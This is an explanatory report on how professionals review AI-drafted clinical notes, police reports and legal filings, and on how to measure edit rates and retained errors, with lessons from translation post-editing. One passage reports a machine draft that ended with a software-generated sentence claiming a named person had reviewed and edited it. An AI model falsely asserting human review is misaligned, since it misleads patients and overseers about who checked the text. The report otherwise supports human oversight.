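# Edit rates and retained errors when professionals review AI-drafted documents

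## From machine draft to signed document

Clinicians, radiologists, police officers and lawyers now sign documents that software has drafted. The software takes a recording, a set of records or a typed instruction (a prompt) and returns a complete text. A professional reads the text, changes what seems wrong or unsuitable, and approves, sends or files it under their own name. Most current products use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write fluent prose on almost any subject. That prose is sometimes false or incomplete, and employers rely on the professional's review to catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them.

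The *machine draft* is the text the system produces, before anyone edits it. The *signed document* is the version that the professional approves, sends or files; the signature may be a typed name or a click. California's Senate Bill 524, a law on AI-written police reports, makes almost the same distinction. The governor signed it in October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. In *California SB 524*, the copy of the law in the AI legislation archive AGORA, the "first draft" is the narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the "official report" is the final version that the officer signs. Only the official report counts as the officer's statement.

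### The workflow in five settings

For a clinic note, the drafting tool is an ambient scribe, software that records the consultation and drafts the note from it. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on these tools, describes the stages. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript with the speakers labelled, and a language model writes a draft note from the transcript, sometimes with help from the patient's existing record. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and it enters the record. Both speech recognition and summarising can introduce errors. In one test on orthodontic dictation, a speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Summarising carries a separate risk because the model has to select what to leave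 out. NHS England's guidance for staff, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, holds the user "responsible and accountable for the accuracy" of whatever goes into the record and requires them to check the notes every time.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. Clinicians saw each patient's message next to a drafted reply and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank page. They could not send the draft directly. One draft told a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and that it would be best to send the stool sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with some sympathy, said to test four weeks after the virus, and explained what would follow if the value came back high.

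Software can draft a radiology report directly from the images. Given a chest X-ray, for example, it writes the findings and the conclusion. The radiologist compares the text with the image, edits it and signs it, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray relies on the signed report to treat the patient.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the sequence for police reports in the United States. Axon makes body cameras, and Draft One is its drafting tool. The camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, and five minutes later the officer can enter the incident type, pick a length and generate a narrative. The draft contains bracketed prompts wherever the audio lacked a detail the report needs, and the system rejects a report that still contains one. Before submitting, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary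 edits and believe it matches their recollection. The default wording adds that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

To draft a court filing with AI, a lawyer usually describes the case and the motion in a prompt. The model returns an argument with citations, and the lawyer is supposed to look up every case before signing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the law and the facts support it.

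In all five settings, the person who signs is answerable for sentences they did not write. O'Kane and colleagues describe clinicians changing from authors to editors, and warn that they could become "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for a machine's mistakes. Review can also affect whether readers are told that AI wrote a text. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) summarises, requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages to patients, but exempts messages that a licensed provider has reviewed. An assurance of review is easy to produce. One machine draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* ended with a software-generated sentence saying that a named person had reviewed and edited the message.

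### Errors before and after the signature

To find out whether a review worked, one has to count the errors in both the machine draft and the signed document. A *draft error* is one in the machine draft, and a *retained error* is a draft error that is still in the signed document. An *introduced error* is one that the reviewer added while editing, such as by mistyping a dose or deleting a needed fact along with a clumsy sentence. The *catch rate* is the share of draft errors that the reviewer corrected.

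*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each written a note from that draft. Five removed the invented procedures and the least experienced left them in, so the catch rate for that error was 83%. Six readings of one error are far too few to generalize about physicians, but the same calculation applies to larger samples.

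The *edit rate* is the share of a draft's words that the reviewer changed. Researchers use several formulas that give different figures for the same draft and final version, so an edit rate means little without its formula. The *unedited share* is the share of drafts that professionals signed or sent unchanged.

The error terms fit together in an accounting identity, which is true by definition:

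errors in the signed document = draft errors × (1 − catch rate) + introduced errors

Take some invented numbers. A reviewer receives 100 drafts that contain 20 errors between them, catches 60% of those errors and introduces 2 new ones. The reviewer has corrected 12 draft errors and retained 8, and the 2 introduced errors bring the total in the signed documents to 10:

20 × (1 − 0.60) + 2 = 10

This calculation doesn't use the edit rate. To continue the invented example, suppose each draft is 300 words long and every error, old or new, involves a single word. The reviewer has then changed 14 words out of 30,000, an edit rate of just under 0.05%, and has signed at least 86 of the 100 drafts without changes. On a dashboard, this reviewer would appear to be approving drafts without checking them. Suppose a colleague reviews the same drafts and rewords a third of each to suit the house style,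 but notices none of the 20 errors and adds none. The colleague's edit rate is 33% and no draft goes unedited, yet the signed documents contain 20 errors, twice as many as the first reviewer left.

Real edits have the same ambiguity. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the software wrote "severe" where a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) was moderate. Correcting that one word could change the treatment. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported correcting errors and restoring missing details, but they also rewrote content to match the norms of their specialty. In the norovirus reply from the Dutch hospital, hardly a phrase of the draft survived, yet someone comparing the two versions cannot tell whether "three weeks" was a draft error or the clinician preferred a safer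 margin.

If a reviewer signs a draft unchanged, the catch rate for that draft is zero and no errors are introduced, so every error in the draft remains in the signed document. A high share of unedited drafts isn't necessarily bad, because those drafts may have had no errors. Any other connection between the edit rate and the catch rate is an empirical matter. Some police departments already act as though one exists, using an Axon setting that blocks a report until the officer has changed a set share of the draft's words, from 10% to 40%. This requirement is mostly a nuisance unless officers who change more also catch more errors.

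Anyone who applies the identity needs a rule for errors that a reviewer replaces with new errors. If a reviewer changes a wrong dose to a different wrong dose, the result could count as one retained error, or as one caught error plus one introduced error. The signed document contains one error either way, but the second convention gives a higher catch rate, so two studies that use different conventions will report different catch rates for identical work.

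The identity also gives every error the same weight, whatever harm it could do. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might cause if left uncorrected. With such ratings, the same calculation can be done for serious errors alone.

### Commission and omission

Draft errors are either *commissions* (false statements, such as the splint that nobody applied) or *omissions* (needed facts left out). In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England lists both as hazards and asks organisations to plan for incorrect information and missing critical information.

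Some errors of commission are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic whose scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Others are harder to spot. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that scribes sometimes insert a plausible diagnosis or symptom that nobody discussed. Even so, a false statement is visible in the draft, so a reader can question and check it.

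Nothing on the page points to an omission. The remaining sentences may all be true and read smoothly, and the reviewer will notice the gap only by bringing the missing fact from memory or from the recording. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out social and psychological context, normal findings and symptoms that the patient had reported. A note that leaves out the patient's worries about work looks just like a note about a patient who had none. O'Kane and colleagues make the same point about omissions, and add that fluent drafts may get less scrutiny than rough ones, a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking).

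Axon's bracketed prompts are meant to make omissions visible, and they probably help when the software detects the gap, which it cannot always do. Axon tells officers that a draft built from the transcript cannot include anything that nobody said aloud, so a gesture, a smell or a weapon on a table will be missing unless the officer mentioned it at the time or adds it afterwards. Checking the report against the audio will not reveal this kind of omission, because the audio lacks the same fact. The errors a checker can find depend on the *reference standard*, the evidence they judge the document against.

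Researchers measure hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) and omissions against different denominators. A missing fact has no sentence in the note to count, so they have to look for it in the source. O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. Omissions were more common, but a smaller share were major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The researchers classed 16.7% of omissions as major, compared with 44% of hallucinated sentences.

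Errors of commission sometimes outnumber omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe that used both video and audio got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and 36 of those errors were commissions. One recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

Deciding that a missing fact was needed also takes judgement. The audit of emergency department drafts found six omissions, but 21 of the 36 notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same cases left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the items were probably of low importance, though a stricter auditor could call those 21 notes defective too.

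For these reasons, a single catch rate can hide how often a reviewer misses one type of error. If the 20 errors in the earlier invented example were ten commissions and ten omissions, the reviewer could have caught 12 by finding nine commissions and three omissions. The overall catch rate would be 60%, but the reviewer would have missed seven of the ten omissions. An edit rate that counts only altered words also leaves out repaired omissions, because restoring a missing sentence alters none of the words already in the draft.

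The two things left to measure are how much the reviewer changed and which errors remained. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2025), asked whether officers using Axon's Draft One were seriously editing its drafts or just approving them, and how often they found and corrected its errors. EFF found that nobody could answer either question, because the draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. California law now requires police agencies to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for a setting that retains original drafts, though it is off by default.

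Comparing the draft with the signed document shows how much changed. Finding the errors that remain also requires evidence of what really happened, which organisations often have privacy reasons to destroy. NHS England's guidance for staff allows the deletion of the recording and the transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary as accurate, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. A clinic that deletes both and keeps its drafts can still calculate its edit rate, but it will have very little left to check the notes against.

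## Measuring how much of a draft was changed

Calculating an edit rate requires both the machine draft and the signed document. The person calculating it must also choose which drafts to include, how to count changes and how to average the results. In the hypothetical clinic described below, the same month of work gives an edit rate of 6%, 41% or 53%, depending only on which drafts are included.

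### Saving both versions

The saved draft should be the text as the reviewer first saw it. A copy taken ten minutes later may already contain corrections, which would make the measured edit rate too low. If the software lets the reviewer request a second draft, both should be kept and the signed document compared with the first. A reviewer who requests another draft has usually rejected something in the first, and it can't be identified if only the last draft is kept.

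*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable way to compare AI drafts with final notes, used at the University of California, Irvine. The hospital's record system kept both in its audit trail, an automatic log of changes. Every note had an identifier and every passage had a section label, such as "History of Present Illness" or "Assessment and Plan" (the clinician's diagnosis and what should happen next). The researchers joined the fragments that shared an identifier and a label, which gave them 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections to compare.

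Drafts have to be matched to notes by a note identifier rather than a visit identifier, because one visit can produce several notes. The Irvine data contained 713 more notes than visits, so matching by visit alone would have left it unclear which draft went with which note. A smaller problem is that if a clinician moves a sentence from the history to the plan, a section-by-section comparison shows a deletion and an addition.

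*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, collected three texts for each consultation: the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the corrected note in the patient's record. The transcript is for counting retained errors later, and it is easiest to save at the time. The researchers excluded the first week of data, when the vendor's trainer was in the department giving one-to-one help. The edits people make while learning a tool are a poor guide to how they will edit after several months of use.

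Each pair also needs the reviewer's identity, the time of signing and the version of the drafting software. In a teaching hospital, a trainee doctor may correct the draft before a senior physician signs it. A log that holds only signatures would attribute the trainee's edits to the senior physician.

### Choosing the denominator

An edit rate can cover all the drafts the software produced, only those someone opened, or only those someone used. These three rates differ most when reviewers throw away the worst drafts.

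Suppose the software produces 100 drafts of equal length for the invented clinic. Clinicians never open 20 of them. They open another 30, dislike them and write their own notes from scratch. They use the remaining 50, signing 20 unchanged and changing 10% of the words in each of the other 30. In the table, unused drafts count as 100% changed.

| Drafts included | Number | Unedited share | Mean edit rate |
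|---|---|---|---|
| All produced | 100 | 20% | 53% |
| Opened | 80 | 25% | 41% |
| Used | 50 | 40% | 6% |

Someone selling the software would naturally quote the bottom row, which accurately measures how much people change a draft, but only once they have decided to keep it. This figure can improve when the drafts get worse. If the clinicians had repaired ten of the 30 drafts they rejected, changing 60% of the words in each, the mean edit rate for used drafts would have been 15%. It was 6% because they rejected those ten drafts instead.

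Opened drafts are usually the best base for judging review, because somebody looked at each one and made a decision about it. The number of discarded drafts should be reported alongside the edit rate, even if the rate includes them, because counting a discarded draft as "100% changed" is a convention. A clinician who writes a fresh note may well reuse half the draft's words by coincidence. "Opened" also needs a definition, because if drafts load automatically with the patient's record, the system will log every draft as opened, including those clinicians never read.

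Some systems record whether the reviewer chose to use the draft. At the Dutch hospital in the previous section, clinicians had to click to start from either the drafted reply or a blank page, which separates used drafts from discarded ones. If a system doesn't record this choice, analysts have to infer it from how much the draft and the final text overlap, and should state what cut-off they used.

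Edit rates are harder to define when a clinician uses only part of a draft. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* often either edited heavily or used only the sections they trusted. Rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany (whose April 2026 workshop slides are in the same file as Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*) doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan at all, because writing it helps her think a case through. A 400-word draft might have 250 words of history and 150 words of plan. If a clinician pastes in the history, changes ten words of it and writes her own plan, her edit rate is 4% of the text she pasted, or 40% of the whole draft if the unused plan counts as deleted. Reporting each section separately avoids having to choose between these figures and shows that the 40% comes almost entirely from the plan.

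Missing data can matter more than any of these choices. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor's editing figure was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Physicians left 143 of those 960 (14.9%) unedited. The unedited share of all the notes could range from 1.9%, if physicians edited all of the other 6,585, to 89%, if they edited none of them. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the 14.9% describes all the notes only if the 960 resemble the rest. An analyst should at least check whether they came from the same physicians and the same months.

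### Counting changed words

Here is a 20-word machine draft:

> Patient reports good control of her blood pressure. Continue lisinopril 20 mg once daily. Return to clinic in three months.

Suppose the doctor actually told the patient to take 10 mg. One reviewer changes "20" to "10" and signs. That is one word out of 20, or 5%. A second reviewer misses the dose but prefers different phrasing:

> She describes good control of her blood pressure. Maintain lisinopril 20 mg every day. Follow up here in three months.

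This reviewer has changed eight words, or 40%, and signed the wrong dose.

With texts this short, anyone can count the changes by eye. For longer ones, the standard tool is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. To calculate it for words, number the draft's words from 1 to m and the signed document's words from 1 to n. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the signed document. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and in the same way D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three options:

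- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes word i of the draft;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts word j of the signed document;
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if one has to replace the other.

A program fills in a grid of these values from the top left corner, and the last cell, D(m, n), is the distance. It is 1 for the dose correction and 8 for the rewording.

A distance of 8 is large for a 20-word draft but trivial for a 600-word one, so researchers divide the distance by length. Some divide by the draft's length m, which is the easiest method to explain but can give a result above 100% when a reviewer adds a lot of text. Others divide by the length of the draft or the edited version, whichever is longer, which keeps the result between 0 and 100%. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* used the longer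 length to compare how much physician-written and model-written summaries were edited, because the two kinds of summary differed significantly in length.

That study also counted characters instead of words. The draft above has 123 characters including spaces, and changing "20" to "10" alters one of them, so the edit rate is 0.8% instead of the 5% found by counting words. Correcting "hypotension" to "hypertension" takes two character changes and reverses the diagnosis. With character counts, small repairs such as a plural or a misspelling count as small changes, while with word counts they count as whole new words. Even so, character counts seem less suitable for clinical text, where one digit can be the entire error.

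*Translation edit rate* (TER) comes from research on machine translation. It adds a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of consecutive words to another place at a cost of one edit, however long the run is:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the reference text

When there are several reference translations, the program counts edits against the closest one and divides by the average length of all the references. Finding the best set of shifts takes too long, so programs look for good shifts one at a time, and the result is approximate.

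Ordinary TER compares the machine's output with an independently written translation, so it penalizes any legitimate difference in wording. The human-targeted form (HTER) uses a corrected version of the machine's own output as the reference. For professional documents, that version is the signed document, and HTER is the number of edits divided by the signed document's length, n. Translation researchers devised HTER for editors who were told to make as few changes as possible, whereas a clinician signing a note can rewrite whatever they like. HTER computed from signed notes therefore includes edits made for taste, which the original procedure tried to exclude.

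The *percentage of draft words changed* is the edit rate in its plainest form:

edit rate = (draft words deleted + draft words substituted) ÷ m

The share of draft words deleted or substituted cannot exceed 100%, but it ignores additions. It also depends on which alignment the software chooses when more than one has the same Levenshtein distance. For example, a program can turn "a b" into "b c" by substituting both words, or by deleting "a" and adding "c". Both take two edits, but the first changes two draft words and the second changes one. The program's rule for breaking ties belongs in the methods section.

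The next table applies four formulas to five edits of the 20-word draft.

| Edit | Levenshtein distance | Distance ÷ draft length | Distance ÷ longer text | HTER | Draft words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the dose | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Reword eight words | 8 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Add a missing five-word sentence | 5 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Delete the last sentence | 6 | 30% | 30% | 43% | 30% |
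| Move the last sentence to the start | 12 | 60% | 60% | 5% | 30% |

The formulas give the same result whenever the reviewer replaces words one for one, but their results differ for additions, deletions and moves. The restored omission in the third row matters most for safety. For professional review, a sensible default is the Levenshtein distance divided by the draft's length, reported with separate counts of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Readers can then calculate the other figures, except HTER, which also requires the number of shifts.

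The unedited share is the proportion of documents with a distance of zero. It needs no alignment and is hard to misread if everyone knows the unit, such as a note or a section. Suppose every note has four sections and reviewers leave 80% of sections unchanged. If all the edits fall in as few notes as possible, 80% of notes are unedited. If no note has more than one edited section, only 20% of notes are unedited.

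An acceptance rate differs from an edit rate because it can count edited drafts as accepted. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study with simulated patients, supervising physicians accepted 93.3% of the messages a diagnostic system had drafted for patients. That figure includes both edited and unedited messages.

### Measures of meaning and clinical content

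All of these formulas give every word the same weight. Yazdany told the workshop about a patient whose tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, was causing serious side effects. She and the patient decided to stop it, but the scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus." The formulas count changing "Continue" to "Stop" as a one-word edit, the same as changing it to "Maintain", which would leave the error in place.

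A *semantic edit distance* tries to measure how far the meaning moved. The usual method feeds each text to a language model that converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the draft's list and v is the signed document's, the distance is one minus their cosine similarity:

semantic distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

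Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of u as a vector. Two texts with identical lists have a distance of 0. The second reviewer's rewording should correctly score close to zero, because the message is the same, but the dose correction may also score close to zero. Two sentences about taking lisinopril once a day are very similar in subject and phrasing, so their embeddings may barely differ even if the dose is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Anyone planning to use a semantic distance should first test it on a few dozen pairs that differ only by a dose, a "not" or a left-right swap.

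*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* argues that embedding scores, and older scores based on shared words, don't show which content changed because they give only one total per note.

A *clinical edit distance* counts the clinical facts, such as diagnoses, drugs, doses and planned actions, that the reviewer added, removed or altered. Software or a human coder lists the facts in each version and compares them. A simple form of the measure divides the number of changed facts by the number of facts in the draft. The 20-word draft has five: good blood pressure control, lisinopril, 20 mg, once daily, and return in three months. Correcting the dose alters one of the five, or 20%, and the rewording alters none. The fact count therefore ranks the dose correction as the larger edit, whereas the word count ranked it as the smaller, at 5% compared with 40% for the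 rewording.

The result depends on how the coder divides the text into facts. A coder who treats "lisinopril 20 mg once daily" as a single fact finds three facts in the draft and gets 33%. Extraction software can also miss a fact in one version and find it in the other, so the comparison records an edit that nobody made. Running the software twice on identical texts, or on texts that differ only in layout, gives some idea of how often this happens.

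Garcia-Agundez and colleagues (2026) proposed a framework for monitoring clinicians' edits that combines lexical (word-based), semantic and clinical distances. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, call such distances coarse proxies for clinically meaningful edits because they don't characterise the content that changed. That seems right, but coarse measures are practical to run on every note, and comparing them is useful. A note with a high lexical distance and no clinical distance has probably been rewritten for style, while a person should read any note with a low lexical distance and a high clinical distance.

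Jeong and colleagues use their own unit, the *atomic edit*, defined as "the smallest unit of textual change attributable to a single underlying clinician intent". The dose correction is one atomic edit. The eight reworded words might be one if the reviewer disliked the software's style, or several if the reviewer had a different reason for changing each phrase. The researchers applied this unit to 30,000 encounters, using a language model to split each clinician's changes to the assessment and plan into atomic edits and describe the likely intent behind each one. They then developed categories that separate clinical edits, which change medical content, from non-clinical edits, which change only layout or style. Clinical edits cover factual corrections, restored omissions, condensing, changes in how specific a statement is, and changes in how confident it is.

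They also divide clinical edits into grounded ones, which the software's input explains, and ungrounded ones, which it doesn't. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit. The addition may be accurate, but the software's input didn't include it, so the omission is hard to call a drafting mistake. Whether the omission counts as a draft error depends on the reference standard, but a clinical edit distance would count the addition either way.

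These categories are more useful to a safety reviewer than any edit distance. But they depend on a language model's guess, from the texts alone, about why someone changed a sentence. The work also comes from researchers with ties to Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe. An organisation copying the method should ask a sample of clinicians to label their own edits and check how often the model's labels match.

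Narrower measures can be more reliable. Cho and colleagues measured how often clinicians replaced everyday language with medical terms. Comparing term counts before and after editing would not have been enough, because everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, as if clinicians had simply shortened everything. So the researchers used a dictionary of 71,386 pairs, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension", and counted a replacement only if the first term had disappeared from a section and its partner had newly appeared there. Ordinary editing rarely passes this test. Confirmed replacements made up about 1.2% of the deletions of everyday terms, and the most common were pairs like "therapy" and "treatment", where any clinical change is hard to see.

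*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) examines another narrow feature, words that express uncertainty. Deleting "likely" from "likely pneumonia" is a one-word edit, but it changes a suspected diagnosis to a definite one.

The remaining option is to ask the reviewer. In the simulated consultations, the supervising physicians reported whether each part of a note gave them a clinically significant reason to edit, and they said yes in 40% of instances across all groups in the study. Asking takes time that the software is meant to save, so it suits a sample of drafts better than routine use. It also finds only the problems that reviewers noticed.

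### Summarising the results

Edit rates are usually skewed, with many small values and a few huge ones, so the mean can be well above the typical value. The Irvine figures show this effect in a related count. Clinicians removed a mean of about 30 more everyday terms per note than they added, but the median was 18. The median and interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the values) describe such data better than the mean does, and a histogram is better still.

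One absurd draft can greatly raise the mean number of words edited. Jodyn Platt's slides, from the same workshop as Yazdany's, reproduce an AI-written passage on whether a patient had pain when lifting her leg. The passage has more than thirty near-identical sentences, including some about getting on and off surfboards, yachts and maglev trains. A clinician can delete it in a few seconds, but the deletion adds several hundred words to the edit count.

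Averaging the edit rates of several notes can also give a different result from pooling them, which means dividing the total words changed by the total words drafted. If a reviewer changes 50 words of a 100-word note and none of a 900-word note, the average rate is 25% but the pooled rate is 5%. The average is better for questions about a typical document, and the pooled rate for questions about total work.

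A note's sections can rank in opposite orders depending on whether edits are measured by count or by percentage. At Irvine, clinicians deleted 73% of the everyday terms in the results section and 43.5% of those in the history. Because the results section is short, that was about five terms per note in the results and 19 in the history.

Results for each reviewer are at least as important as the overall figure. In the pilot with the missing vendor data, physicians' average edit rates ran from 1.9% to 69.3%, a spread that no single median conveys. Cho and colleagues grouped the 207 Irvine clinicians who had contributed more than ten sections. Most made moderate changes, 28 cut terms very heavily, and four showed no change in terminology in any section. The number of groups means little, because the researchers told the algorithm to find three. The four clinicians matter more, since someone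 should find out whether they read the drafts. They would have had no visible effect on the overall average. (They may not be pure rubber-stampers either, since correcting a dose doesn't alter a count of terms.)

Differences between reviewers also reduce how much a large sample can tell. Fifty notes from one physician resemble each other, so they carry less information than fifty notes from fifty physicians. The *design effect* expresses the loss:

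design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of notes per reviewer and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variation that comes from differences between reviewers. Suppose 20 physicians sign 50 notes each and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 notes estimate the average edit rate about as precisely as 64 independent notes would. A noticeably more precise estimate requires more physicians, because more notes from the same 20 would barely help.

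An analyst can account for differences between reviewers with a mixed-effects model, which estimates that variation separately, or by resampling whole reviewers instead of single notes when calculating a confidence interval. Some published p-values were calculated without either adjustment. In their note-level tests, Cho and colleagues treated 35,439 notes from 241 clinicians as independent observations. This overstates the certainty of their results, although the changes they found are large enough that the direction is hardly in doubt.

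### Where the figures go wrong

Most false edit rates come from a handful of causes, and each leaves a recognisable trace in the data.

- Moved text. Word-level Levenshtein counts a moved paragraph as deleted and then added. The distance is high while HTER is low, and the deleted words reappear among the inserted ones.
- Template text. The record system may add headings, a medication list or a signature line after the reviewer finishes. The same string then turns up as an insertion in hundreds of notes, and the unedited share drops to almost nothing. The remedy is to remove these strings from both versions before comparing them.
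- Formatting. Bullets, capitals and line breaks can all register as edits, and so can spacing. Changing "20 mg" to "20mg" turns two words into one and costs two edits, twice as many as correcting the dose. If the edit rate collapses once the analyst standardises the layout, most of it was formatting. Decimal points have to stay, however. A program that strips all punctuation turns "1.0 mg" into "10 mg", and a reviewer's correction of a tenfold overdose disappears from the data.
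- Later addenda. Clinicians add to notes after signing, when a test result arrives or a colleague asks a question. An analyst who extracts the current version of each note will find that the edit rate for January is higher in June than it was in February. The fix is to use the text as it stood at the first signature.
- A late copy of the draft. If the system saves the draft only when the reviewer closes the window, the two versions match and everyone seems to approve everything. A site or software version where almost every document is unedited deserves a test with a deliberate edit before anyone blames the staff.

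Vendor figures need separate treatment because the buyer often cannot see the formula. The pilot measured the "percentage of words retained", and the researchers reported the remainder as the percentage changed. This is straightforward if "retained" means the share of the draft's words that survive, but it could also mean the share of the final note's words that came from the draft. If a physician keeps every word of a 200-word draft and adds 200 more, the first definition gives 100% retained and the second gives 50%. A vendor's figure for the share of notes that were "minimally edited" is just as unclear unless the vendor states the threshold for "minimal".

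A buyer who can't get the vendor's formula can often work it out by running test documents through the system. Two edits from the earlier table distinguish its four formulas. In the first test, the buyer adds a five-word sentence to the 20-word draft and signs it. In the second, the buyer moves the last sentence of a fresh copy to the start and signs that. Results of 25% for the first test and 60% for the second mean that the vendor divides the Levenshtein distance by the draft's length. Results of 20% and 60% mean that it divides by the length of the longer text, 20% and 5% mean that it uses HTER, and 0% and 30% mean that it uses the percentage of draft words changed. Any other pair means that the vendor is measuring something else, and the buyer should ask what it is before reporting the figure.

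## What machine translation showed about post-editing

Translators were correcting machine drafts professionally long before clinicians were. They call this *post-editing*, which *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) defines as identifying and correcting the errors in a machine's translation. Much of the research on post-editing concerns productivity, but a few studies also counted the errors editors missed.

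### Three kinds of effort

Krings's *Repairing Texts*, a 1994 German thesis published in English in 2001, introduced the usual division of a post-editor's work into three kinds of effort. *Technical effort* is the physical work of typing, deleting and moving text. *Cognitive effort* is the mental work of finding errors and planning corrections. *Temporal effort* is the time spent on both.

Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019) explain in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* that technical and cognitive effort don't always rise and fall together. An obvious error may need a lot of retyping, while a subtle one may take a few keystrokes and a good deal of thought. Edit distance measures only technical effort, and only part of it, because it compares two finished texts and misses the work of an editor who rewrites a sentence three times and then restores the original. A keystroke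 log would record the rewriting, but it records nothing when an editor reads a sentence carefully and leaves it alone.

Researchers have tried to measure cognitive effort by tracking eye movements and timing the pauses between keystrokes, often with a minimum pause length of one or five seconds. But an editor who stops typing may be planning a correction, rereading the last one or thinking about something unrelated. Koponen and colleagues cite one experiment on a literary text in which post-editors typed less than people translating from scratch. The post-editors also paused less often but for longer, which a count of keystrokes would not have shown.

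The same error can take more or less editing depending on who fixes it. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, gave five translation students a Finnish machine translation of a BBC page that promised to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to". The draft said something like "unless you ask us to be". One student added a single word, to give "unless you ask us not to publish". Two others changed the verb and wrote "unless you forbid it". Both repairs restore the meaning but have different edit distances, and the researchers could not tell from the texts which had taken more effort. Another student deleted a word and left the phrase ungrammatical, which also counts as an edit.

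### What HTER was built to measure

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced HTER, the edit rate based on a corrected version of the machine's own output, to score translation software. Asking people to judge translations was laborious. The main automatic alternative, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with human reference translations. HTER agreed with human judgements of quality better than BLEU did, even when BLEU used the same kind of corrected references. With four references, HTER agreed with human judges at least as well as a second human judge did.

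HTER is a good measure of the software if editors correct every error and change nothing else. Missing an error lowers HTER and makes the software look better than it is, while rewording a good sentence raises HTER and makes the software look worse. Koponen and colleagues therefore recommend having several people edit the same text, and assessing the corrections themselves. Edit rates are also hard to interpret when used to judge reviewers, since a low rate could mean that the draft was good or that the reviewer was careless.

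### Light and full post-editing

Translators also follow instructions about how much to change. *Full post-editing* aims for a text as good as a human translation, while *light post-editing* aims for one that is accurate and understandable, and leaves the style alone. The international standard for the work, ISO's *Translation services* (2017), better known as ISO 18587, covers full post-editing by humans and the skills that post-editors need. It covers light post-editing only in a non-binding annex. In full post-editing, editors are supposed to make the result indistinguishable from a human translation while keeping as much of the machine's text as they can.

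Koponen and Salmi based the instructions for their students on the standard's principles for light post-editing. The students had to keep as much of the draft as possible, make the meaning and grammar correct, and check for extra or missing information. They could restructure a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear.

Under such rules, a low edit rate partly shows that the editor followed instructions. A post-editor who changed 40% of a good translation would be doing the job badly. Axon's minimum-edit setting for police reports, by contrast, requires a certain amount of editing.

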